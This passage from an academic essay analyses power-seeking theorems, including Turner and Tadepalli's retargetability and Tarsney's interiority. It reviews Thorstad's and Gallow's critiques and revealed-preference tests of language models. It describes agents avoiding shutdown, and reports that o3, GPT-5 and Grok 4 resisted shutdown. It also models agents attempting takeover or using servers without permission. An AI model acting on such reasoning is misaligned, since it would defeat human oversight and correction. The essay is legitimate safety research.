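| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Staying alive is best in four of the six orders. If being eaten is best, swapping its utility with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. Each goal that favours death therefore has two counterparts that favour survival.

The six rows form an orbit, which is the set of all settings produced by permuting the values of a single setting. The settings are usually utility or reward functions, but a program that takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man left only when the number is 1 also has an orbit of six settings.

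Let A be the smaller set of outcomes, here just being eaten, and B the larger one, here the two fruits. A decision rule takes a setting and gives the probability of choosing from each set. It is n-retargetable from A to B if, for every orbit, there are n permutations that meet three conditions:

- Applied to any setting in the orbit that makes A more likely than B, each permutation produces a setting that makes B more likely than A.
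- The new setting is one that the rule allows.
- Two different permutations never produce the same new setting, even from different starting points.

The theorem is that if a rule is n-retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit the settings that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1.

To prove this, suppose m settings in an orbit favour A. Each of the n permutations sends these to m different settings that favour B, because a permutation never sends two settings to the same place. The third condition prevents overlap between the settings produced by different permutations, so at least n × m settings favour B. In the Pac-Man case, m and n are both 2, which gives the four orders in the table.

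### Which decision rules the theorem covers

Nothing in this proof requires the agent to choose the best outcome. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same n-to-1 tendency for several other rules. With the utilities above, the rules give these probabilities of survival, where each column covers two of the six orders:

| Rule | Being eaten is worth 10 | Being eaten is worth 5 | Being eaten is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
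| Maximise utility | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimise utility | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boltzmann choice with β = 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | over 0.999 |
| Draw two outcomes at random and take the better | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Satisfice: pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Quantilise: pick at random from the best two-thirds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first four rules favour survival in four of the six orders. The last two favour it in only two, but they never favour being eaten, and the theorem does not count ties.

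The row for minimisers is useful because a forecaster who can't tell Armstrong and Mindermann's maximiser from their minimiser can still make this forecast. More generally, the theorem covers any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, as long as B contains n copies of A.

Risk-weighted agents are not on Turner and Tadepalli's list, but the argument works for them too. Their score for a lottery depends only on its probabilities and the utilities attached to them, so if the utilities move to other outcomes, the choice moves with them. The forecast therefore doesn't require independence. The argument may fail for agents with preferential gaps. If such an agent keeps the default whenever its utility functions disagree, and the default is shutdown, swapping the utilities may not change its choice.

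The condition about copies also matters, because having more options is not quite enough. Suppose going right offers only two gambles, a 70% chance of the cherry and a 30% chance of the apple, or the reverse. Going right still offers more options than going left. But if the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 9 and 0, a maximiser gets eaten in four of the six ways to assign them. For instance, when being eaten is worth 9, the better gamble is worth at most 7.

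A rule that always sends Pac-Man left does not meet the definition, because no permutation of the utilities moves its choice from A to B. A rule that picks a final outcome at random also ignores the utilities, but it meets the definition trivially because it favours survival under every setting. Pressing buttons at random is different from picking an outcome at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare it to turning a steering wheel at random, which is not the same as driving to a random destination.

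### An agent with habits

A trained agent's behaviour may fall between these extremes, depending partly on its goal and partly on habit. The rule that multiplies each action's base probability by exp(u/β) can represent this mixture. Turner and Tadepalli cover only Boltzmann choice, where the base probabilities are equal. The following figures are a new calculation, not taken from their paper.

Suppose the base policy gives shutdown a probability of 0.9 and each of two alternatives 0.05. The three actions have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 in every possible order. The middle columns give the probability that the agent avoids shutdown:

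| β | Shutdown is worth 1 | Shutdown is worth 0.5 | Shutdown is worth 0 | Orders that favour survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 2 of 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 4 of 6 |

At β = 1, the agent will probably shut down even if that is the worst outcome by its own utilities. Survival becomes more likely than shutdown in two orders once β falls below about 0.38, and in four once it falls below about 0.17. The count matches the one for Pac-Man only in this last range.

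Habits can also favor survival. If the base policy gives shutdown a probability of 0.1 and each alternative 0.45, survival is more likely than shutdown in all six orders at β = 1. So for an agent with strong habits, a forecaster would learn more by measuring how often the model accepts shutdown before reward training than by counting goals.

### A theorem about training

A trained agent has at most one of the goals in an orbit and doesn't switch between them. Turner and Tadepalli describe retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces. The developers supply one reward function, while the theorem describes what would happen across all its permutations.

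The main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game where the player must get past deadly traps to leave the first room. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave. Rewards for objects in other rooms therefore can't affect what it learns, and changing them can't retarget it away from the first room. A somewhat better algorithm could find a sword three rooms away. If it learned to stay in the first room for a key, the key must have carried the higher reward, and swapping the two rewards would make it leave for the sword.

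Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because developers want methods that they can apply to many tasks. A method that could only teach a robot to clean rooms would be less useful than one that could teach it anything. They wrote in 2022 that agents of the time posed no danger of this kind because they couldn't learn such complex strategies. Since then, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 have often avoided shutdown to finish a set of maths problems, which weakens that argument.

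The forecast also depends on whether the agent's goal is about its own actions or their results. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the rewards depend on the moves themselves, most permutations of the rewards favour one of the other four moves, and the player dies. If they depend on what the player sees much later in the game, most permutations favour climbing down. A forecaster using this counting method therefore has to know which kind of goal training gave the agent.

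### Trained agents in new situations

Developers don't choose rewards at random, so counting every permutation of a reward function includes many that nobody would use. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only training-compatible goals, which are those for which the agent's actions were optimal in every state it visited during training. For the agent that learned to run to the end of a level, the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end.

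They then put the agent in a state it has never seen. One action shuts it down, and in their model the agent gets the shutdown state's reward only once. Other actions lead to states that the agent can keep returning to, which they call recurrent. Training never visited any of these states, so swapping their rewards leaves the agent's goal compatible with its training.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent can reach a recurrent state in one step and stay there. Its discounted visits to that state add up to 10. If shutdown gives a reward of 12 and the recurrent state gives 1 per visit, shutting down is better, because staying is worth only 10 in total. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth 1 and staying worth 120, so the agent keeps running. If there are n recurrent states and the discounted visits to each add up to more than 1, the agent avoids shutdown under at least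 n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, so nine such states would be enough for 90%. At this discount factor, a state where the agent can stay counts only if it is at most 22 steps away.

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions openly:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Every goal in the training-compatible set is equally likely.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
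- The discount factor is high.
- The agent can't get from the new state back to any state it visited in training.

Some of these assumptions are harmless simplifications, but the argument depends heavily on others. If rewards could be negative, an agent that expected to lose a point at every step might shut down to stop the losses. The assumption that the agent never returns to familiar states also excludes ordinary cases. For example, an agent working overnight that ignored a shutdown signal would probably go back to writing its report, a task it had done many times in training.

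### How many ways there are to be shut down

The philosopher David Thorstad criticises these theorems in detail in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem for optimal agents implies that most reward functions favour going there.

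Pac-Man illustrates the effect. Suppose the game has twelve possible outcomes, all with different utilities, and ten of them are game-over screens that Pac-Man can choose between if he is eaten. A game-over screen is then the best outcome in ten-twelfths of the possible rankings of the outcomes, so most goals favour being eaten.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two bad options. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case developers have an easy way to make agents safe. Or they can say a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and treat them like a single shutdown state. But then the number of states is little help in predicting what an agent will do, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown relied on that number.

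Turner had replied to a similar objection in *MDPs are not subjective*. He argues that the number of states depends on how the developers encode the agent's observations and actions and on how the environment works, not on the observer. Saying that a game-over screen is really an enormous number of states is a claim about the encoding, which can be checked, and it is false for Pac-Man. If it were true, Turner says, optimal policies would tend to choose death.

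This reply shows that the counts aren't arbitrary, and it accepts the first of Thorstad's options. That option may be inconvenient for developers, because for an agent that acts in the outside world, Dreamland would have to contain a copy of everything the agent could otherwise bring about. But the reply doesn't address the second option. Two screens that differ by one pixel are different states under the encoding, yet a trained network will probably value them almost equally. The thousands of screens that Pac-Man could reach by staying alive may likewise amount to only a few outcomes that the network treats differently. So a forecaster needs to count the differences that the agent cares about, which the encoding doesn't reveal.

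### Whether permuted goals matter

Thorstad also objects that we can't infer what an agent will do from facts about permuted versions of its goal. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but that doesn't show that he only narrowly avoided becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would create many more permutations in which he prefers a crime, without making him any more likely to commit one.

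In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) called a related problem designer neutrality. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the agent, whereas a forecaster wants to know what will happen given the choices those people are likely to make. Turner and colleagues had partly conceded this, noting that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they think avoiding all the bad ones may be hard.

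Krakovna and Kramar give the best answer, because their permutations change only the parts of an agent's goal that training did not determine. If developers never tested what an agent wants in some situation, its goal there could have been different without anyone noticing. Langosco's coin experiment shows that this happens.

Thorstad replies that training constrains behaviour well beyond the situations it contains. An agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. Treating every goal compatible with the training as equally likely ignores this generalisation.

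He is right about that assumption, but the argument can work with a weaker one. Suppose a goal that favours shutdown is at most c times as likely as each of its n swapped versions. Then, ignoring ties, the agent accepts shutdown with probability at most c/(c + n). With nine recurrent states, this upper bound is 10% if c is 1 and 50% if c is 9. If c is 1,000, the bound is 99%, so the theorem predicts almost nothing.

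Nobody has measured c for a large model. The coin experiment and Brown and Young's mazes suggest that generalisation follows patterns rather than resembling a random draw. This counts against equal likelihood, but it doesn't show that training favours shutdown. Training would be more likely to favour shutdown if developers included many shutdown requests in it, a proposal Thorstad welcomes.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) avoids the dispute by not counting goals. It argues that if a goal requires an agent to keep operating for some time, shutting the agent down too early makes the goal harder to achieve. The paper concedes that this gives the agent an incentive to resist shutdown but doesn't predict that it will resist, since it may have stronger reasons to comply.

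### From keeping options to disempowering people

Even if most agents keep their options open, it doesn't follow that they will take control away from people. Thorstad separates three claims that writers on AI risk often conflate: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that many will pursue so much of it that humanity permanently loses control. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

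The theorem's definition of power doesn't close this gap. An agent has power if it is in a good position to achieve its goals, and an agent that wants to save whales can seek power in that sense without harming anyone. Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people could remove some of an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but acknowledged that they did not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers other agents.

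A model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, which Thorstad discusses in the earlier paper, deals with resources directly. It divides the universe into regions and gives the agent preferences about what happens in each. The agent will take resources from regions it doesn't care about if it can use them better elsewhere. This conclusion doesn't depend on counting goals, but it holds only if the agent is indifferent to the people in those regions, or cares about them less than about what it could do with their resources. The dispute is over whether a trained agent would be like that.

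Defenders of the counting argument could instead apply it to control itself. An agent that shares the world with people can't arrange everything as it likes, so an agent in sole control could bring about many more combinations of outcomes. This argument is reasonable for agents that are certain to succeed, but much weaker for agents that might fail, because their options are gambles, as in the version of Pac-Man where he couldn't be sure of either fruit.

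Suppose an agent can either cooperate and choose among 10 outcomes, or try to seize control. If the attempt succeeds, it can choose among 1,000 other outcomes, but if it fails, people shut the agent down. The utility of every outcome, including shutdown, is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the attempt has a 10% chance of success, only about 10% of expected utility maximisers prefer it to cooperating, mostly agents that don't mind being shut down. If the chance is 90%, about 62% prefer it. The extra 990 outcomes make little difference when the chance is 10% because the agent will probably never get to choose among them. Tarsney similarly concludes, using a different argument, that instrumental convergence may have limited predictive value in general but is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

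## Which agents prefer plans that keep more power

Counting goals can show only that most agents would keep their options open, but a result by Tarsney can sometimes show that a particular agent will. He defines power without mentioning goals, and proves that every expected utility maximiser will choose an option that leaves it with sufficiently more power than the alternative, unless it values all outcomes equally.

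### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney's agent faces a finite decision tree with at least three possible outcomes, and it can randomise between plans. Its power at any point in the tree is the set of lotteries it can still bring about from there.

Suppose the overnight agent must choose between a small server and a large one. On either, it can aim for no report, a short report or a full report. The small server gives it a 60% chance of the outcome it aims for and a 20% chance of each of the others. On the large server, the chances are 80% and 10%. By randomising its aim, the agent can produce any lottery that gives every outcome at least a 20% chance on the small server, or at least a 10% chance on the large one. The large server therefore allows every lottery the small one does, and leaves room to shift some probability from any outcome to any other.

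To model an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals, Tarsney uses a randomly generated utility function. The probability distribution behind it must meet three requirements:

- Swapping utilities between outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely.
- Every region of possible utility functions has some probability.
- There is no chance that all outcomes have the same utility.

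A way of ranking positions by power is weakly convergent if a maximiser with such a utility function is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. The claim has to hold for every distribution that meets the requirements. Tarsney proves results for four rankings:

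| Branch i has more power than branch j if | Convergence |
|---|---|
| Inclusion: i offers every lottery that j does, and some others | Strict |
| Interiority: every lottery on j lies in the interior of i's set | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion: inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes on j | Weak |
| Permuted interiority: interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes on j | Strict |

An agent may not prefer a plan whose set of available lotteries includes another plan's, because it may not want any of the extra lotteries. Suppose switching an agent off at midnight ensures that there will be no report, and the agent could also ensure this if left running. If it wants no report, it is indifferent to being switched off. Tarsney thinks survival usually gives an agent more power at least in the sense of inclusion, since a surviving agent could do nothing and get roughly the lottery that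 would have followed its destruction. Free information also never shrinks the set of available lotteries, because the agent can ignore it.

Relabelling weakens the prediction further. Suppose branch j offers a single lottery, with a 90% chance of a full report and a 5% chance of each other outcome, while branch i offers every lottery in which a full report has at most a 50% chance. Swapping the labels "short" and "full" puts j's lottery in the interior of i's set, so a maximiser with unknown goals is more likely to take i, but an agent that cares only about full reports takes j.

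### Why every maximiser takes the large server

The proof for interiority has four steps:

1. Branch j has finitely many plans without randomising, so one of its lotteries, L, has the highest expected utility available there.
2. L lies in the interior of branch i's set, so branch i also offers every lottery close enough to L.
3. The agent values some outcome more than another. Take a small probability ε from the worse outcome and give it to the better one. If ε is small enough, branch i offers the new lottery.
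4. The new lottery's expected utility is higher by ε times the difference between the two utilities. Branch i therefore offers something better than the best lottery on j.

"Interior" here means that a little probability can be moved from any outcome to any other. Every lottery on j must therefore give every outcome some chance, or step 3 might have no probability to take away. For the servers, ε can be as large as 0.1.

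The agent that valued a short report at 0.75 gets an expected utility of 0.75 from the small server and 0.875 from the large one. To get the large server, it would accept up to a one-in-seven risk of ending up with no report. The result therefore also predicts that agents will accept some risk or loss to gain this kind of power, though how much depends on their utilities.

Interiority is a demanding condition. Tarsney acknowledges that most real choices involve tradeoffs, where each action rules out something that another leaves open. A shutdown that makes "no report" certain also fails the condition, because it gives every other outcome zero probability.

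### What no ranking can predict

Tarsney proves that no measure of power that ranks every pair of positions is even weakly convergent. This includes one he considers that averages the highest probability the agent could give each set of outcomes.

In his counterexample, the agent chooses between two kinds of control over three outcomes. It can rule out one outcome and get an even chance of the other two, or raise one outcome's chance to 60% and leave the others at 20% each. An "easy to please" agent that is happy with anything except no report should rule out no report, for an expected utility of 1 instead of 0.8. A "hard to please" agent that values only a full report should raise the chance of a full report, for an expected utility of 0.6 instead of 0.5.

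If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, ruling out the worst is better when the middle one is worth more than 1/3. This would be true for two-thirds of agents if utilities were drawn independently from a uniform distribution. Another distribution could meet all of Tarsney's requirements and still make nearly every agent place little value on the middle outcome, so the forecaster has to know something about how the utilities arise.

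This problem matters less if one option is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no position can be worth more to a maximiser. The agent that got 0.75 from the small server would risk up to a 25% chance of no report to gain absolute power, and one that cared only about full reports would risk up to 40%. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, because expected utility changes smoothly as the set of lotteries changes. But an agent whose prospects are already worth 0.98 would accept at most a 2% risk. Tarsney also expects the prediction to be much weaker in a world of many competing agents, where none could come close to absolute power.

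An agent can gain this kind of power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each go along with any topping another suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't defer, one agent's power depends at least partly on the others lacking it.

### Agents that can't rank their options

Tarsney assumes much more of expected utility theory than his proof uses. The extension that follows is new and does not come from his paper.

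Suppose an agent has preferential gaps and finitely many utility functions. All the proof needs is that the agent strictly prefers some lottery p to some lottery q, so that at least one function ranks p higher and none ranks it lower. Take any lottery L on branch j and form

L + ε(p − q).

This changes the probability of each outcome by ε times the difference between its probabilities under p and q. If ε is small enough, branch i offers the new lottery. The expected value of each utility function u changes by ε(EUᵤ(p) − EUᵤ(q)), which is never negative and is positive for at least one function. The agent therefore strictly prefers the new lottery to L.

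So for every plan on branch j, the agent strictly prefers some plan on branch i. It doesn't strictly prefer any available plan to the one with the highest average across its utility functions, so that plan must be on branch i. An agent that compares whole plans and never follows one when it strictly prefers another available plan will therefore take branch i, even if its preferences are incomplete.

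For example, suppose the agent is choosing a server for work that will produce the corrected thorough draft (utilities 7 and 4, as before), the readable draft (1 and 8) or the compromise (3 and 5). It can't rank any two of these drafts, but it prefers a coin flip between the first two to the compromise, and this one preference is enough.

| Plan | Thoroughness | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Small server, aim for the thorough draft | 5.0 | 5.0 |
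| Large server, aim for the thorough draft | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Large server, aim for the readable draft | 1.8 | 7.3 |
| Large server, aim for the compromise | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Large server, aim for the thorough draft with probability 11/14, otherwise the readable one | 5.1 | 5.1 |

Only the randomised plan beats the small server on both measures. If the agent couldn't randomise, its preferences would allow it to stay on the small server. An agent with Wentworth's veto rule might also stay. If it expected to aim for the thorough draft on either server, the committee member for readability would veto the move because the readability score would fall from 5 to 4.5.

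Thornley's neutral agents, which won't give anything up to change when they are shut down, also prefer power in the sense of interiority. Suppose the outcomes include 9 pages by midnight, 10 pages by midnight, and various results at dawn. Moving a little probability from 9 pages to 10 doesn't affect the chance of either shutdown time, so a neutral agent prefers the shift. It would therefore take a branch with more power. This doesn't contradict Thornley's prediction about resisting shutdown, because in his cases the agent has to give something up to resist, whenever the shutdown comes. In the overnight example, an agent that resisted could no longer write 10 pages by midnight, so resisting doesn't leave open every outcome that allowing shutdown does.

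### Agents that weigh risk differently

The extension doesn't require independence either. Moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one produces a lottery that stochastically dominates the original, so a risk-weighted agent prefers it if its risk function is always increasing. For example, if r(p) = p² and a short report is worth 0.75, the small server scores 0.57 at best and the large one 0.77.

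Easwaran generalised Buchak's theory to agents that give infinite weight to the worst or best cases but still respect stochastic dominance. These agents also prefer the shifted lottery, as does an agent with absolute priorities. If an agent with absolute priorities prefers p to q, p does better on the highest-priority function that distinguishes them, so adding ε(p − q) to any lottery raises its value on that function without changing its value on any higher-priority function.

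Conditional value at risk does not always respect strict dominance. An agent that maximises the average of its worst 10% of results has no reason to prefer the large server. Both servers have at least a 10% chance of the worst outcome, so every plan gets the same score.

Risk-weighted agents must also carry out their plans. Suppose the overnight agent, with r(p) = p² and the usual utilities, can keep the job or hand it to another system. If it keeps the job, it will see the result of the server check before deciding whether to send the short report, carry on for a full one or delete everything. If it hands the job over, there is a 98% chance of a short report and a 1% chance of each of the other two outcomes. That lottery lies in the interior of the set of lotteries the agent could bring about by keeping the job.

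An agent that sticks to its plans keeps the job and sends the short report whatever the check shows, which scores 0.75. A sophisticated agent predicts that it would carry on after a good result, so keeping the job scores only 0.711. Handing the job over scores 0.735, so this agent gives up the more powerful position.

Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, proves a closely related result. More informative evidence always gives an agent more plans to choose from, and it is always at least as good for an agent that is certain to follow the plan that was best in advance. This holds even if the agent violates independence. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, call this kind of defence somewhat trivial. It does assume away the difficulty, but the assumption is useful to a forecaster because an experimenter can test whether an agent carries out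 its plans.

Expected utility maximisers also need some trust in their future selves. Tarsney assumes they are certain that their utilities won't change and that they will keep maximising. Neth shows in *Rational Aversion to Information* that a maximiser unsure how it will update its beliefs can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information.

### Where the extension fails

The argument doesn't apply to an agent with no strict preferences, which could take either server. Such an agent might be indifferent between all outcomes, or it might have two utility functions that rank outcomes in exactly opposite orders.

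Cyclic preferences cause a different problem. If the agent strictly prefers some other plan to every available plan, it has to follow a plan worse than some alternative whichever server it chooses. Each plan on the small server is worse than some plan on the large one, but that then doesn't determine which server the agent chooses.

Limits on computation can also keep an agent on the small server. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.7 would stop there if it considered that server first, since the best plan on it is worth 0.75. Larger menus also take longer to search, so it can be rational to prefer a curated list, as Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence*. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers satisficers, but it compares how many goals favour each choice, while the argument from interiority applies to every agent that meets its conditions.

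A fully rational maximiser may refuse the large server if it objects to taking it. Suppose the server belongs to another team, and the agent would have to use it without permission. If the agent cares about this, a full report written there is a different outcome from a full report written on its own server, so the large server no longer offers everything the small one does. When the utilities of the three reports range from 0 to 1, the large server is worth between 0.1 and 0.2 more than the small one. An aversion worth more than 0.2 always keeps the agent on the small server, and one worth less than 0.1 never does.

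Tarsney accepts that such aversions rule out absolute convergence. He suggests that agents might still be more likely than not to choose power, because an observer who knows nothing about an agent has no reason to think it more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. This argument is reasonable for a random agent but doubtful for a trained one, since developers try to teach models not to exceed their permissions.

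An agent's aversion to disempowering people could still be too weak to prevent a catastrophe, and Thorstad describes two ways this could happen. The agent might see far too little wrong with disempowering people, which he calls catastrophic underweighting, or it might value some other goal so much that the goal outweighs the harm, which he calls rapid swamping. He doubts that ordinary training errors would be large enough to cause either. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The refusal shows that the model could recognise the objection, but it is weak evidence of what an agent would do with a real opportunity.

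### Gallow's three tendencies

Gallow thinks a forecast about the real world should allow for an agent that cares which action it took as well as what followed. In his model, different actions therefore never lead to the same outcome, so neither inclusion nor interiority can hold.

Gallow imagines a superintelligent maximiser whose desires nobody knows, and represents them by random utilities. Every outcome has the same average utility, and each utility's distribution is symmetric around that average. The utilities are also independent, so we can't infer how much the agent likes one outcome from how much it likes others. Under these assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two options whose expected consequences differ. With n options, it chooses each with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three. He still finds three tendencies in the agent's choices.

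If the utilities of all outcomes follow the same normal distribution, the agent is more likely to choose options with more predictable results. A gamble averages the utilities of many outcomes, so it is less likely to be the best option or the worst. Suppose the agent can choose a certain outcome or either of two gambles, each with four equally likely outcomes. It chooses the certain outcome about 40% of the time and each gamble about 30% of the time.

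Suppose an agent can keep its current desires and choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. If it keeps its desires, it can choose the better of two outcomes by its present standards, while changing them leaves it with only one. If the utilities of all three outcomes are drawn from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two-thirds of the time. Gallow claims only that agents in many such decisions are more likely to keep their desires than to change them. This is weaker than the claim that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, which *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues against.

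Suppose an agent is offered ten prizes, one a day, and can either take today's prize and stop or wait for the next. If the prizes' utilities come from the same distribution, the first prize is the best only 10% of the time, so the agent has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day, which keeps its later choices open.

Gallow argues that the last of these, though it sounds like a preference for power, is different from a preference for survival or resources. In one of his examples, an agent can choose a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so an agent that commits to a plan in advance is much more likely to play, all else equal.

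Gallow sees no general reason why acquiring resources or better technology would leave less to chance. An agent that improves its own intelligence may find its later choices harder to predict. He concludes that the tendencies at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

A commenter on Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?* argued that most agents with random desires would gain resources and technology early to have more control over the world later. Gallow replied that if such an agent commits to a plan in advance, it is equally likely to prefer either one of any two plans. More plans may begin with seeking power, but those plans also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which effect was stronger.

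The commenter answered that comparing plans in pairs is misleading. Even if each plan in any pair of complete plans is equally likely to be the better one, nearly all the best plans might begin by improving the agent's technology. The prizes are a similar case, since taking the first prize is as likely to be best as any other single plan, but nine of the ten plans begin by waiting. The commenter added that one could remove both of Gallow's effects by using a predictable world where better technology makes each action more effective without adding new actions.

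The two servers can be used for such a test because both offer the same three aims. An agent that cares only about the report always takes the large server. But if it also cares which server it used, and the six resulting outcomes have independent uniform utilities, it does so only about 60% of the time.

Gallow said that objections should target his way of assigning probabilities to desires, and the independence assumption does look too strong. An agent trained to write full reports on one server will probably value full reports on another. Brown and Young's agents, for example, kept their preferences for particular shapes and colours in new mazes. But an agent that has learned to value reports may also have learned to avoid using other people's servers, and Tarsney's strongest result applies only if the agent doesn't care whose server it uses. To predict which server it will take, a forecaster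 has to estimate how much the agent minds using someone else's server compared with how much the extra power would help.

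## Testing the conditions on language models

To estimate how strongly an agent prefers not to use someone else's server, a forecaster has to infer a trade-off from the agent's past choices. This works only if the choices are consistent enough for one set of preferences to fit them. Economists and psychologists have consistency tests that need only a record of choices, and since 2023 researchers have applied several to language models.

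### Choices from a budget

Suppose the overnight agent has $10 a night to spend on processor time and storage. Prices change from night to night:

| Night | Price of processor time | Price of storage | Units bought (processor, storage) | Cost | Cost of the other night's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2, 4 | $10 | $8 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 4, 2 | $10 | $8 |

An agent that buys one bundle when it could have afforded another reveals that it likes the first at least as much. A chain of such choices reveals the same about the first and last bundles in the chain. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that if an agent's choices reveal that it likes bundle x at least as much as bundle y, then x costs at least as much as y whenever the agent buys y.

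The agent in the table violates GARP. On the first night it revealed that it likes (2, 4) at least as much as (4, 2), but on the second it bought (4, 2) for $10 when (2, 4) cost only $8. It could have bought (2, 4) and spent the remaining $2 on something extra, which it would have liked better than (4, 2) if it wants more of both goods. Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices like these satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function that increases with each good fits them all. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) recommends such tests for AI systems because nobody has to supply correct answers.

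The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious a violation is. Researchers multiply every budget by a fraction e before deciding what the agent could have afforded, and the index is the largest e at which the choices satisfy GARP. At e = 0.9 the agent has $9 a night, which still covers the other night's purchase, so the contradiction remains. It disappears when e falls to 0.8, so the index is 0.8. A trader who bought each bundle for $8 on the night it was cheap and sold it to the agent for $10 on the other night would make $4 on $20 of sales.

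A high index means little if almost any choices would have produced one. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed measuring a test's power by how often an agent choosing at random would fail it. Suppose an agent spends its whole budget each night but divides it at random between processor time and storage. It violates GARP only if it buys less than 3⅓ units of processor time on the first night and less than 3⅓ units of storage on the second. The chance of that is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so the agent passes 89% of the time, and its average index is 0.98. With ten such pairs of budgets, each for different goods, it would have only a 31% chance of passing all ten tests. If both prices had doubled from the first night to the second, no choices could have violated GARP.

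Passing GARP also doesn't show that an agent maximises expected utility. Suppose an agent buys claims that pay $1 if the server survives and others that pay $1 if it crashes. With $10 to spend and both claims at $1, it buys 3 survival claims and 7 crash claims. When survival claims rise to $2 and it has $12, it buys 4 of each. These choices satisfy GARP because the first purchase would have cost $13 at the new prices, more than the agent had. But a risk-averse expected utility maximiser with fixed beliefs would never buy more survival claims and fewer crash claims when the relative price of survival claims rises. Andrews describes a stricter condition, from Echenique and Saito, that excludes such choices.

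### Repeated choices between two options

An agent that can give different answers to the same question needs a test based on probabilities. Let P(A, B) be the probability that the agent picks A over B. If P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least 1/2, weak stochastic transitivity requires P(A, C) to be at least 1/2 too. Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A, C) to be at least as large as both P(A, B) and P(B, C).

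Let A be a thorough draft, B a readable one, and C a copy of B with a typo. 70% of the time, the agent gives more weight to thoroughness and ranks them A, B, C. The rest of the time, it gives more weight to readability and ranks them B, C, A. It therefore picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C every time, and A over C 70% of the time. These choices satisfy the weak condition but not the strong one, which would require the agent to pick A over C every time.

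The strong condition matters because researchers often describe a language model's preferences with one score per option plus random noise, as in the standard Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models. The gap between the scores of A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. If the agent usually picks A over B and B over C, and the noise is the same for every pair, it must pick A over C at least as reliably as it makes either of the other choices. An agent that violates the strong condition therefore doesn't fit any model of this type, whatever the shape of the noise.

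The agent with the three drafts does fit a mixture model, in which it draws a complete ranking at random before each choice. For up to five options, choice probabilities fit some mixture exactly when P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) is at most 1 for every three options A, B and C. A mixture can violate even the weak condition. If an agent draws the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often, it picks A over B, B over C and C over A each two-thirds of the time.

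With five options, both conditions exclude most possible sets of choice probabilities. About 12% satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and 5% fit a mixture, according to *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025).

### Completeness when the model has to answer

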